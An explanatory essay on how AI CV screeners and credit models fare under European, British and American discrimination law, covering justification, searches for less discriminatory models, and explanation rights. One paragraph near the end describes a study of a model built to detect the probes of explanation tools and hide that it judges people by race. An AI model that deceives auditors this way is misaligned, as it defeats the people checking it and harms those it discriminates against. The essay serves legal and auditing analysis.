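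Lady Hale said that the burden of proof is on the employer, but that the claimant must challenge the employer's assertion that it could have done nothing else. The tribunal must consider any alternative that is suggested or obvious. In the CV case, dropping the career-break points is an obvious alternative once people know about them. If the model is opaque, the claimant may not know what alternative to suggest.

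### Weighing the benefit against the harm

A deployer can still lose after showing that no other measure would work as well. In *CHEZ*, the Court told the Bulgarian court to weigh the harm even then. The high meters were stigmatising, and customers could not check how much electricity they had used. Most of them had not been accused of tampering. The Court left the final decision to the Bulgarian judges but indicated that the practice seemed impossible to justify.

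The employer can estimate the harm its screener does. If the screener passed 500 applicants, with men and women passing at the same rate, 250 women would get through instead of the current 200. If the employer then hires 20 of the 500, and everyone who passes has the same 4% chance, those 50 fewer places mean about two fewer jobs for women. The benefits to weigh against this harm are the 150 hours of recruiters' time saved and any improvement in the people hired. An employer that can prove only the saved time would probably lose the case.

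If the screener had passed 255 men and 245 women, women would have lost five places, or about a fifth of a job. Lady Hale noted in *Essop* that a practice is easier to justify when the group's disadvantage is smaller. Crossland Solicitors' *Cost considerations and justifying indirect discrimination* reports that, under *Heskett*, an employer can also defend a stop-gap that would be disproportionate in the long term, but that this becomes harder the longer the stop-gap lasts. An employer that uses an untested screener for one urgent hiring round is in a better position than one still using it three years later.

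### An accurate system that reproduces inequality

Suppose the screener correctly predicts that people returning from a career break produce less in their first months. More women than men take such breaks, so more women get low scores. The employer might argue that the screener only measures an inequality that society created.

That argument does not prevent a claim. In Naeem's case, the Prison Service said that Muslim chaplains earned less because it had not needed them earlier, not because of anything peculiar to Muslims. The Supreme Court replied that nothing peculiar to womanhood makes women do more childcare either. The reason for a disadvantage need not be unlawful or within the employer's control.

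Accuracy helps the employer justify the screener. Sargeant and Magnusson distinguish true differences between people, which the law sometimes allows a decision-maker to use, from errors in a model's estimates. If returners produce 4% less in their first six months and the model predicts 10% less, the extra six percentage points are error, and using them serves no legitimate aim.

Even the 4% may not be enough. The tribunal in Naeem's case found that chaplains needed at most six years to reach full professional standard, but they took 17 years to climb the old pay scale. Rewarding experience could not easily explain the other 11 years. Similarly, an employer might justify considering a break that ended last month, but would struggle to justify considering one that ended ten years ago. If returners catch up within six months, a short training course might also do less harm than rejecting them.

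*CHEZ* raises a further difficulty for systems that predict misconduct. Suppose a model correctly finds that 5% of one group of benefit claimants commit fraud, compared with 1% of other claimants. If it flags everyone in that group, it flags 19 honest people for every dishonest one. Whether a court accepts this probably depends on what happens to the people flagged. A brief check of their paperwork is easier to defend than stopping their payments.

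### Reasons written after the claim arrived

Many employers will not have thought about objective justification until someone sues them, but British law still allows them to do so then. In *Seldon v Clarkson Wright and Jakes* (2012), a case about direct age discrimination, the Supreme Court said that an employer may articulate its aim afterwards, but that it must be the employer's actual aim. The test applies to the practice itself, which can be justified even if nobody wrote down the reasons for it.

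A validation study carried out after the claim can be good evidence. The employer will find it harder to change its stated aim. If the purchase memo mentions only lower staff costs, the employer will have trouble convincing a tribunal that it bought the system to hire better accountants. In *Elias* (2006), about compensation for British civilians interned by Japan during the Second World War, the Court of Appeal said that judges should look with great care at justifications first produced for the hearing.

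A late justification can also fail for lack of data. The employer may want to show that the old process was slower or less fair, but may have deleted the figures. British public authorities also have a separate duty to consider equality when they make a decision, and a study done afterwards cannot show that they did.

### A system justified for some people but not for others

Homer was a retired police officer who gave legal advice to police forces. When he was 62, his employer refused to promote him to a new top grade because he had no law degree. He was due to retire at 65, and a part-time degree would have taken at least four years.

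The employer said that the degree requirement helped it recruit and retain good staff. The UK Supreme Court accepted this aim but distinguished recruitment from retention. A degree requirement might attract new recruits without helping to retain an experienced adviser hired under different rules. The tribunal had not considered whether denying the top grade to people in Homer's position was reasonably necessary, so the Court sent the case back to it. According to Brightmine (2012), the tribunal then found that the requirement was not justified.

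An employer should therefore expect a tribunal to ask whether its screener is justified for the people it disadvantages. The screener might be accurate overall mostly because it predicts well for recent graduates, whose CVs look much alike, while its scores for people returning to work are little better than guesses. It would then harm people returning to work without serving the employer's aim. A claimant could support this argument with the weak result for women in the earlier validation study.

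Lady Hale said that an answer to a discrimination claim has to cover everyone whom the rule affects in the same way, although an employer may make an exception for the claimant alone as a matter of good management. Lord Mance worried that an exception for people close to retirement could discriminate against younger staff who needed the degree just as little. Similarly, an employer that sent all women's CVs to a human reader would risk discriminating against men. It could instead send every CV with a career break to a human reader, whatever the applicant's sex. Lady Hale gave the example of London Underground, whose new rosters disadvantaged women because most single parents were women. London Underground could have solved the problem by making arrangements for single parents of either sex.

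### The same facts under American law

Suppose the employer's validation study finds the correlation of 0.25, and its expert then tests a version of the screener that gives no points for an unbroken work history. The correlation falls to 0.23, while 255 men and 245 women pass. If both correlations hold for all applicants and scores follow a bell curve, the average performance of those who pass would fall by

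1.27 × (0.25 − 0.23) = 0.025

standard deviations, where 1.27 is the average score of the top quarter. That is roughly the difference between the 50th and the 51st percentile.

| Question | United States | Europe and Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Does the screener serve the employer? | Probably: the scores relate to job performance | Probably: the scores relate to the aim |
| Would the other version do? | The claimant must prove that it would, and it is slightly less accurate | The employer must prove that it would not |
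| Is the harm out of proportion? | Not a separate question | Probably: 45 more women would pass at a tiny cost in accuracy |
| Likely winner | Employer, if the court requires an equally effective alternative | Claimant |

The claimant might also win in the United States, because not every court would treat such a small loss of accuracy as decisive.

The European test can also be easier for the employer to meet. Suppose a hospital has to staff a new ward within three weeks and uses a screener once. It passes 270 of 1,000 men and 230 of 1,000 women, a gap of about 2.1 standard errors. The hospital has no data on job performance, but its recruiters read 200 of the rejected CVs and would have interviewed only six of those applicants. A British tribunal could accept this. The need was real, the measure was temporary, the disadvantage was fairly small and the screener rejected few people the recruiters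 wanted.

If an American court found that the gap was a disparate impact, the hospital would have to show that the screener was job related. The recruiters' review shows only that the screener agrees with recruiters, which may well not be enough under *Albemarle*. The American defence is tied to the job, whereas *Bilka* lets an employer rely on any real need of the business.

### Context and certainty

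In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter and colleagues regard the flexibility of the European test as intentional and useful. They point out that the seriousness of a disparity depends on the kind of harm, whether it falls on a minority and the history behind it. This flexibility suits AI because organisations can use the same model for very different purposes. A ten-point gap matters less if a screener selects who receives a newsletter about vacancies than if it selects who gets an interview. A fixed limit would apply equally to both uses and give developers a reason to tune their models to stay just inside it.

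The drawback is that a deployer cannot know beforehand how much proof will be enough. Lawyers could not have advised the Prison Service confidently about its pay scale, since the tribunal and the appeal tribunal disagreed about it. Homer's employer learned only after a Supreme Court judgment that its degree requirement was unlawful. An employer that spends heavily on testing its screener may still lose because a judge gives more weight to the 50 women than the employer did.

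Wachter and colleagues warn that the lack of agreed measures can harm claimants too, because would-be discriminators can design their systems around whichever fairness metric suits them best. The burden of proof limits this, since the employer has to persuade a tribunal that its metric is sensible. But a claimant without an expert may find it hard to challenge it.

The outcome is least certain when the court weighs benefit against harm. An employer can predict fairly well that it will need evidence of its aim, the screener's performance and the options it rejected. But it cannot get a general guarantee that using the screener is justified. If a vendor sells one screener to 500 employers and a tribunal finds that one of them was justified in using it, the other 499 must still prove their own needs and explain why their own alternatives were inadequate.

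## Showing that no less discriminatory system would do

A European employer has to prove that no less harmful practice would have met its aim. In the United States, the claimant can win by proving that there was such a practice. The obvious alternative to an AI system is another version of the same system.

### Why equally accurate models can treat groups differently

Two models that are each right about 78% of people can be wrong about different people. One CV screener might make most of its mistakes by rejecting qualified women, while another with the same accuracy spreads its mistakes evenly between the sexes and so passes more women. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. It arises partly because training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random starting values and the order of the training examples. If a developer trains the same kind of model twice on the same data,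 the two versions may give different results for some applicants.

Black, Koepke and colleagues conclude in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups almost always exists, unless the developer happens to have found the best one already. If so, a deployer cannot assume that narrowing the gap would reduce accuracy. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) notes that multiplicity, the existence of many equally accurate models, also makes predictions look arbitrary. If two such models disagree about an applicant, her rejection depends partly on which one the employer happened to use.

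### How to search

Before training any models, the employer should write down what the screener is meant to predict and how much loss of accuracy the employer could tolerate. If it sets that tolerance later, it can choose one that excludes an inconvenient model. It then divides its past cases into three sets: one for training models, one for comparing them, and one that nobody uses until the end.

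The easiest way to produce alternative models is to retrain the model with different random starting values or on a resampled version of the training data. The employer can also remove inputs, such as the points for an unbroken work history, or add inputs that reveal more about applicants' skills. It can move the pass mark or change what the model predicts. Black and colleagues describe how, in models for selecting American tax returns to audit, predicting how much money an audit would recover instead of whether there was fraud reduced the disparity without new data.

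The employer measures each candidate model's accuracy and impact ratio on the second set, discards those that lose too much accuracy, and picks the one with the best ratio. It then measures that model again on the third set, because the best ratio among many models is usually due partly to chance. Suppose sixty models all have a true gap of ten percentage points between men and women. With 2,000 people, each measured gap has a standard error of about 1.9 points. If these errors were unrelated, the smallest measured gap would be only about 5.5 points, with an impact ratio of about 0.8. Models that judge the same people share much of their error, so chance lowers the smallest gap by less in practice, but a court should still ask for the figures from the third set.

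The record should list every candidate system, both of its figures and the reason for rejecting it. The reason should be specific enough for a court to check, such as "accuracy 2.1 points lower, tolerance 1 point" rather than "unsuitable".

An employer could keep retraining indefinitely, so it also needs a reason to stop. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule. The employer first states the cost of training one more model and the value of reducing the gap by one point. An algorithm then uses the models trained so far to calculate an upper limit, which holds with high probability, on the expected reduction from training another. The employer stops when a reduction of that size would be worth less than the cost. If retraining costs £5 and the employer values a point at £1,000, it stops once the limit falls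 below 0.005 points.

Hays and colleagues tested the rule on public credit and housing data. After about 60 models, each new one brought an improvement of only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases fewer than ten models were enough. The result could serve as a certificate for a court, but an employer that puts a low value on equality could stop almost immediately. The certificate also covers only one way of producing models, so an employer that retrained sixty times with the same inputs would still not know the effect of dropping the career-break points.

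### A worked example

Suppose the employer once gave every applicant a work test and has kept 2,000 of those cases, 1,000 men and 1,000 women, for the final comparison. Of these applicants, 800 passed the test. The screener is right when it passes one of those 800 or rejects one of the others. The employer compares its current model with two alternatives, which each pass 500 people.

| Model | Accuracy | Passed by the model and the work test | Men passing | Women passing | Impact ratio |
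|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 78.0% | 430 | 300 | 200 | 0.67 |
| A | 77.9% | 429 | 276 | 224 | 0.81 |
| B | 74.0% | 390 | 256 | 244 | 0.95 |

The standard error of the current model's accuracy is

√(0.78 × 0.22 / 2,000) = 0.0093

or about 0.9 percentage points, and it is nearly the same for the other two. A is 0.1 points less accurate than the current model, which amounts to two people out of 2,000. B is four points less accurate, or 80 people.

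Because the models were tested on the same people, they can be compared more precisely using only the cases where one was right and the other wrong. Suppose the current model was right and A wrong in 101 cases, and the reverse in 99. The difference of 2 has a standard error of √200, or about 14, so the 95% range runs from A being 1.5 points less accurate than the current model to 1.3 points more accurate. Suppose the counts for B were 190 and 110. That difference of 80 is 4.6 standard errors, so B really is less accurate.

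### Who has to prove what about A and B

In the United States, the outcome for A may depend on how closely it must match the current model to count as "equally effective". On these figures alone, there is about a 44% chance that A is truly at least as accurate as the current model, so a claimant who had to prove strict equality would narrowly fail. There is about a 90% chance that A is no more than one point worse, so she would win if a court accepted a one-point tolerance.

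The statute does not specify how well an alternative must perform or how much more it may cost. When Congress amended the law in 1991, it told courts to apply the concept of an alternative practice as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*, but the Supreme Court had not clearly defined the concept by then. Because Congress was rejecting the stricter standard in *Wards Cove*, Black and colleagues infer that an alternative need not perform identically and may cost somewhat more. Some lower courts have nevertheless required an "equally effective" or "equally valid" alternative, as does the Office of Legal Counsel in its June 2026 opinion. In 2023 the EEOC preferred "comparably effective".

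The claimant must also show that the employer "refuses to adopt" the alternative. In *Allen v. City of Chicago* (2003), a federal appeals court took this to mean that the employer must have had an opportunity to adopt it. An employer that first hears of A from the claimant's expert could switch to A and say that it never refused. That argument is much weaker if the employer's own records show that it had already found and rejected A.

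B would probably fail in an American court, because few courts would call it equally effective. The claimant could reply that an employer with 20 jobs to fill can manage with 390 good candidates instead of 430, which is a fair point about the employer's purpose. B's main drawback is that 22% of the people recruiters interview would be unsuitable, instead of 14%.

In Europe the same uncertainty about A counts against the employer, because the employer cannot prove that A would serve it worse, and A passes 24 more women. An employer that had already switched to A would have a good defence against the argument that it should use B, because it could prove that B passes 39 fewer suitable people. It would still have to persuade the tribunal that these losses, or the extra interviews, outweigh another 20 places for women.

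### How a claimant could find an alternative

Kim and Eisler (2026) argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that this stage is easier for claimants when an algorithm makes the decision. An expert can remove an input from a model, retrain it and count who passes, whereas nobody can propose a less discriminatory version of a manager's judgment and measure the difference. Kim and Eisler concede that claimants usually lack the information to run such a test, and employers tend to treat models and training data as trade secrets.

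*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution. The claimant's expert trains as few as seven small models on a small sample of the data. The expert uses them to estimate a curve of the lowest error attainable at each size of gap, then uses a formula to extend the curve to models as large as the employer's, without having to train one. If the employer's model lies well away from the curve, better ones should exist. The employer must still hand over a sample of its training data and estimates of the model's size and the amount of data used to train it.

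Cen and colleagues tested the formula only on synthetic data. Their method also shows that a better model should exist but doesn't produce it, and American courts have rejected alternatives that seemed speculative.

### The argument for a duty to search

Black and colleagues would move the work to the deployer. Their argument has four premises:

1. For almost any prediction task, there are several models with similar accuracy and different effects on groups.
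2. Developers seldom find the fairer ones by accident, because they usually look only for accuracy.
3. Developers can search much more cheaply than claimants. They have the data, and they already compare many versions of a model, so measuring one more thing adds little.
4. American law requires a practice with a disparate impact to be necessary or to meet a legitimate need, and a model isn't necessary if reasonable effort would have found an equally accurate one that does less harm.

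They conclude that a deployer should have to show, as part of its business-necessity defence, that it made a reasonable search for less discriminatory alternatives. Even if the deployer showed this, the claimant could still point to an alternative that the search missed.

The first three premises are plausible, although the first does not show that the fairer model will be much fairer. The fourth is the most open to dispute, though it has some legal support. In *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971), a federal appeals court held that an employer had to show that no acceptable alternative would do as well with less racial impact. The 1978 Guidelines made a reasonable search for alternatives part of a validity study, and in *EEOC v. Dial Corp.* (2006) another appeals court still considered alternatives when deciding whether the employer had proved necessity. But the 1991 Act gives the complaining party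 the burden of showing an alternative practice. A court that also made alternatives part of the employer's burden would have to explain why Congress gave them a separate stage.

In Europe, where the employer already bears this burden, the four premises mainly show what a convincing defence would contain.

The main practical evidence comes from Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers. It voluntarily let an independent monitor examine its model, and the monitor found that Black applicants had significantly lower approval rates than white ones. The monitor tried every subset of the model's inputs, along with different training settings, and found several models that had smaller gaps and performed within the margin of uncertainty around the original's performance. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach because it would "unacceptably compromise the accuracy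 of its models". The process took almost two years, and Upstart had changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement.

The case supports the claim that fairer models exist and that the company could have found them sooner. But Upstart reasonably worried about using the margin of uncertainty to decide which models are equal, because the margin grows as the data shrink. In the worked example, A would count as equal to the current model. If the employer had tested only 200 cases, the margin would have been nearly six points either way, and B would have counted too. Courts would do better to set a tolerance based on how much performance the business can give up, and ask for enough data to detect a loss of that size.

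### What a search cannot find

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) examines how much a search can achieve. Barocas also co-wrote the proposal for a duty to search, and the paper seems intended more to make the idea workable than to attack it.

When the groups really differ, a deployer can correctly argue that accuracy and equality must conflict, but only if its model is very accurate. Suppose 450 men and 350 women passed the work test. A perfect screener would pass exactly those people, with an impact ratio of 0.78. Any screener that passed men and women at the same rate would make at least 100 mistakes, so it could be at most 95% accurate. The employer's model is 78% accurate, well below this limit, so a screener could in principle match its accuracy and pass men and women at the same rate. The calculation does not show that the employer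 could train such a screener from the information in CVs.

Laufer and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a less discriminatory model exists at a given level of performance is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. However, a firm with full information about the population can efficiently get very close to the least discriminatory model. The law could therefore reasonably require firms to avoid a clearly worse model, even though requiring them to find the best one would be unreasonable.

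The gains may not hold on new data. Laufer and colleagues searched among up to 100 retrained models at a time and tested the selected one on new data. On an income dataset, the search narrowed the gap between groups by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the type of model. By their measure, one type also became more useful and another less useful. On a much smaller credit dataset with little disparity to begin with, none of the improvements was statistically significant. In the worked example, A narrows the gap by 4.8 points, more than any of these searches did, so an employer would probably have to change the inputs to find it.

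By the time a case reaches court, the parties have seen all the data. An expert could build a complex model that memorises the past cases and beats the employer's on every measure, but it might be useless for the next applicant. Laufer and colleagues would therefore ask whether it is reasonable to expect the alternative to do better in future, which is easiest to judge when both models are of the same type. Laufer and colleagues would also be wary of hindsight, because an employer might choose between two models that looked identical and learn only from later applicants that the one it rejected was fairer.

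For the same reason, courts should be careful with records of rejected models. With one common type of model on the income data, the search picked the model that turned out fairest on new data only 30% to 37% of the time, so an employer that searches honestly will regularly reject a model that later proves fairer. If courts treated every such rejection as an admission, employers would stop searching or stop keeping records. The figures the employer had when it chose are better evidence of its conduct.

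### Cost

Hays and colleagues quote a financial-services blog's complaint that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed". Their stopping rule partly answers this complaint, at least for retraining. Black and colleagues would not accept money already spent on the worse model as an excuse. They would expect a firm to follow practices that research and experience have shown to work, and to make more effort where the disparity is larger. Adding an impact measure to a routine search over training settings costs very little, but collecting new data on thousands of applicants can be expensive.

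The US Department of Housing and Urban Development has changed its position on when a firm can reject a less discriminatory alternative because of its cost. In 2020 it said that firms need not accept "materially greater costs" to adopt an alternative, and in 2023 it said that an alternative does not fail simply because it costs somewhat more. Neither statement specifies how much a firm must spend on looking for one.

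### Using sex or race to choose a model

An employer that picks A because it passes more women has taken sex into account, and 24 fewer men pass as a result. That can be risky under *Ricci*, in which New Haven had discarded the results of its exams for promoting firefighters. Black candidates had passed at a little over half the rate of white candidates, and none had scored high enough for an immediate promotion, but the Supreme Court held that a gap in pass rates was not the strong basis in evidence that the city needed to discard the results.

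The city's defenders pointed out that the exams could have given more weight to the oral part, which would have brought some Black candidates into contention. The Court found no evidence that this weighting would have been an equally valid way to choose officers. It added that changing the weights after seeing the results would have been unlawful. But it said employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity.

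The safest course for an AI system is therefore to train candidate models without sex as an input, compare them on old cases, and choose one before it scores any real applicants. Black and colleagues argue that choosing a model this way is not a decision made about any individual because of race or sex. They accept that training a model to equalise pass rates may raise legal concerns. Rescoring current applicants after seeing who passed looks much more like *Ricci*. The 1991 Act forbids separate pass marks for men and women in employment tests. In Europe they would normally be direct discrimination against men, with narrow exceptions for positive action.

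Even the safest course is riskier than it was. A man who would have passed under the old model could argue that the employer chose the new one to change how many men pass. The Supreme Court may clarify how far that argument goes when it decides its pending case on race-neutral school admissions in Montgomery County. Bloomberg Government reports that the Justice Department's opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for disparities at all. But an employer that stops testing cannot tell whether it has an alternative like A.

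### Measuring a gap without sensitive data

An employer can search for fairer models only if it knows who belongs to which group. EU data-protection law gives special protection to data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, though not to sex or age. The AI Act originally gave only vendors of high-risk systems explicit permission to use such data for bias testing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended that permission in July 2026 to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk.

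The permission covers only processing that is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that could, for example, lead to unlawful discrimination, and only when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. The deployer must restrict access to the data, keep other parties from seeing them and record why it needed them. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that is sooner. According to Mondaq, the EU's data-protection bodies had recommended limiting such testing to cases where the risk of harm from bias is sufficiently serious. The regulation states that it does not oblige deployers to test.

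These conditions affect what the deployer can later prove. The ban on access by others may make it hard to use an outside auditor. If a claimant sues after the employer has deleted the data, nobody can repeat the analysis, so the employer should at least keep the totals for each model and group. But deployers will find it harder to argue that data protection prevented any testing, now that the law expressly allows it.

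Organisations without such data sometimes guess. American lenders, who generally may not ask about race outside mortgage lending, often estimate it from surnames and addresses. Errors in these estimates usually make a gap look smaller. If the employer in the example guessed sex from first names and got 10% of each sex wrong, the apparent pass rates would be 29% for men and 21% for women. The impact ratio would appear to be 0.72 instead of the true 0.67.

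### When the deployer cannot retrain the model

Many employers send CVs to a general-purpose language model with a set of instructions instead of training their own screener. Only the vendor can retrain the model, so these employers have fewer alternatives to test. But they can still change the instructions, the pass mark and what recruiters do with the result, all of which are part of the practice that the claimant challenges.

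Changing the instructions is the nearest equivalent to retraining, since their wording can affect how a language model treats different groups. The employer could write 40 versions, some of which tell the model to ignore career breaks, and run each on the 2,000 old cases. That makes 80,000 runs, which would cost £800 at a penny each. The stopping rule from Hays and colleagues could apply, provided the employer draws the versions at random from a collection it fixed in advance. No version could tell the model to favour women, because that would be direct discrimination.

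A lower pass mark can improve the impact ratio without making the screener any fairer. If scores follow a bell curve, passing 1,000 people instead of 500 would let through about 563 men and 437 women. The ratio would rise from 0.67 to 0.78, but the gap in pass rates would grow from 10 to 12.6 percentage points. The change would still help the 237 additional women who pass. Reading the extra 500 CVs at six minutes each would take recruiters 50 hours. The employer should count men and women again after that review, because the recruiters may have their own preferences.

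The employer can also run the same past cases through other vendors' models before it signs a contract. A European tribunal is unlikely to accept that a screener was necessary just because the employer could not alter it, since the employer could have bought another or used none. The employer would need to show what it tried and why the other products, or recruiters working alone, would not have met its need.

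General-purpose models may also make the American claimant's task easier. If the court orders the employer to disclose its instructions and a set of past cases, her expert can try other instructions on the same model without training anything. This works only while the vendor still offers the version the employer used.

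## Explaining an individual decision

Pass rates and validation studies show how a CV screener treats large numbers of people, but a rejected applicant is more likely to ask why it rejected her. Sometimes the deployer has to answer before anyone sues. The answer is useful evidence only if it is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the rejection, not just a plausible reason. EU data-protection law and American credit law both require something close to faithfulness, but the usual ways of explaining an AI decision often don't achieve it.

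### EU data-protection law

The Austrian woman known in court as CK, who could not get a €10-a-month phone contract, asked Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the company that had scored her, to explain. It told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, showed her a score that suggested very good credit, and said the rest was a trade secret. In 2019 an Austrian court found that this response breached the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The company told CK nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough.

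In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this duty, and the company cannot refuse to explain because its system is complex. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The company also had to explain why the score it showed her did not match the decision.

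The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, but CK may not be able to check that hers is faithful. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she would need the formula, her own value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not give her a right to all of this. If the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, the company must give it to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see. A deployer therefore can't refuse every request by calling its model a trade secret, but the rejected person may have to rely on someone else to check the explanation.

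This right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. Mondaq's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects* explains that the Court held in 2023 that even a credit score counts as such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. In the CV example, the screener rejects 1,500 people whose CVs no recruiter reads, so they should have little trouble showing that the right covers them. An applicant would have a weaker case if a recruiter read every CV and treated the score as one factor among several.

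The judgment remains good law. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but they were still under negotiation in August, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). British courts may consider the judgment but need not follow it. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 separately requires organisations to give people information about significant automated decisions and let them contest the result.

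### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer if a decision based on a high-risk AI system seriously affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page. The Act lists recruitment and credit scoring as high-risk uses. The decision need not be fully automated, so Article 86 could help a job applicant even if a recruiter read their CV. Partly for this reason, Grozdanovski thinks Article 86 may be easier to use than the GDPR in recruitment cases, though neither guarantees disclosure. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

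Article 86 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but it is unclear whether anyone can use it yet. The July 2026 amendments postponed most duties for high-risk systems until December 2027. White & Case point out that the delay covers only Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. However, Chapter III also contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk, on which Article 86 depends. Article 111 of the amended text on EUR-Lex also says that the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use when Chapter III takes effect only if their design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this exempts every CV screener now on the market until its design changes significantly. A claimant could reply that legislators who wanted to postpone Article 86 would have said so. Until a court decides, she would be safer relying on the GDPR if it covers her case.

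*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that courts should interpret Article 86 generously, in the light of *Dun & Bradstreet*, and that an explanation should let people recognise discrimination. Article 86 and the GDPR provision interpreted in that case both use the word "meaningful". But "the main elements of the decision", which Article 86 requires, could be much less than the procedure actually applied, which *Dun & Bradstreet* requires. An employer might try to satisfy Article 86 with two sentences. BEUC has asked for official guidelines to prevent this.

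### American credit refusals

American lenders have had to give reasons for their decisions since the 1970s. This requirement is meant to discourage them from discriminating, according to a passage quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*.

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to state the specific principal reasons for refusing credit. These reasons must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored", as quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023). A lender may not just cite its internal standards or a low score. According to the appendix published by CustomsMobile, a lender also may not just tick the nearest reason on the standard form if the true one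 is missing.

The notice can still be very short. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the official commentary, which says a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A woman whose notice lists "length of employment" would not learn whether the model had penalised her maternity leave.

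These duties still apply, although the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has recently cut back its fair-lending rules. It withdrew its 2022 guidance on refusals by complex algorithms in May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists its 2023 guidance on the standard forms among the withdrawals. The regulation behind both remains in force. In April 2026 the CFPB finalised its rule that the Act does not cover disparate impact, but none of the three main changes listed in Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* concerns refusal notices. The rule took effect on 21 July, though Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not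 agree with it. If they do, a refused borrower would have to prove disparate treatment, and the lender's stated reason would become more important.

Federal law does not generally require American employers to give applicants a reason for rejecting them, but an employer facing a disparate-treatment claim has to produce one and may well ask the AI system for it.

### Dividing a score among its causes

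A feature attribution divides a score among the inputs that produced it. Suppose the CV screener has a pass mark of 60 and gave an applicant 50. She differs from a typical successful applicant in two ways: she took a two-year career break, and her professional training is more than five years old. The employer changes these facts on copies of her CV and scores each copy.

| | Recent training | Old training |
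|---|---|---|
| No career break | 70 | 62 |
| Career break | 64 | 50 |

Together the two facts cost her 20 points. But the break costs 6 points if her training is recent and 12 if it is old, so there is no single figure for what it cost her. A common solution, the Shapley value, comes from game theory. It averages a fact's effect over every order in which the facts could be added:

career break: (6 + 12) / 2 = 9

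old training: (8 + 14) / 2 = 11

A real screener has too many inputs to try every combination, so software estimates the answer. SHAP, a popular tool, approximates Shapley values. Another tool, LIME, makes many altered copies of the CV, scores them, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original.

On these figures, the employer would report old training as the main reason. But suppose it instead compares her with someone who narrowly passed with a score of 62, and who had equally old training but no career break. The break is then the only difference, and it accounts for all 12 points. Both attributions correctly describe the model, but only the second points clearly to a criterion that disadvantages women. American credit law gives lenders a similar choice. The official commentary on Regulation B lets them identify the main reasons by comparing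 an applicant either with people who scored at or just above the pass mark or with all applicants.

Different attribution methods can also give conflicting explanations in practice. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues applied six such methods to the same predictions, including predictions about credit and reoffending. The methods often gave different results for which inputs mattered most, and sometimes for whether an input had raised or lowered the score. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often run into such disagreements. Many could only settle them by choosing a favourite method.

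A dishonest vendor could also design a model to make these tools produce misleading explanations. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a model that judged real people by race alone but switched to an irrelevant factor when it detected the artificial copies that the tools create. LIME then reported the irrelevant factor as the main one. Most vendors are unlikely to do this, and disagreement between methods where nobody has tampered with the model will probably cause more trouble in court.

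Even an attribution made in good faith may not show how the decision would have changed if the applicant's details had been different. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that for reasonably complex models, popular methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at some questions like this. They found that changing the input and rerunning the model can work better.

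### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the applicant's data that would have reversed the decision. Software finds it by searching for the smallest change to the CV that lifts the score to the pass mark. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this kind of explanation for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), and the Court of Justice suggested something very close to it in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

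The applicant in the example has at least two such explanations. She would have scored 62 without the career break, or 64 with recent training, and either score would have been enough. Anyone with access to the same version of the screener can check both statements by running it again, which makes them much better evidence than an attribution.

Their weakness is that the employer can choose which one to give her. If it tells her only about the training, the statement is true and may help her next application, but she will not learn about the criterion that could support a claim of indirect discrimination. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2020) similarly notes how much discretion such explanations leave to the decision-maker. A court could reduce this discretion by asking for every change that would have been enough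 on its own to let her pass, or by letting her choose the changes to test.

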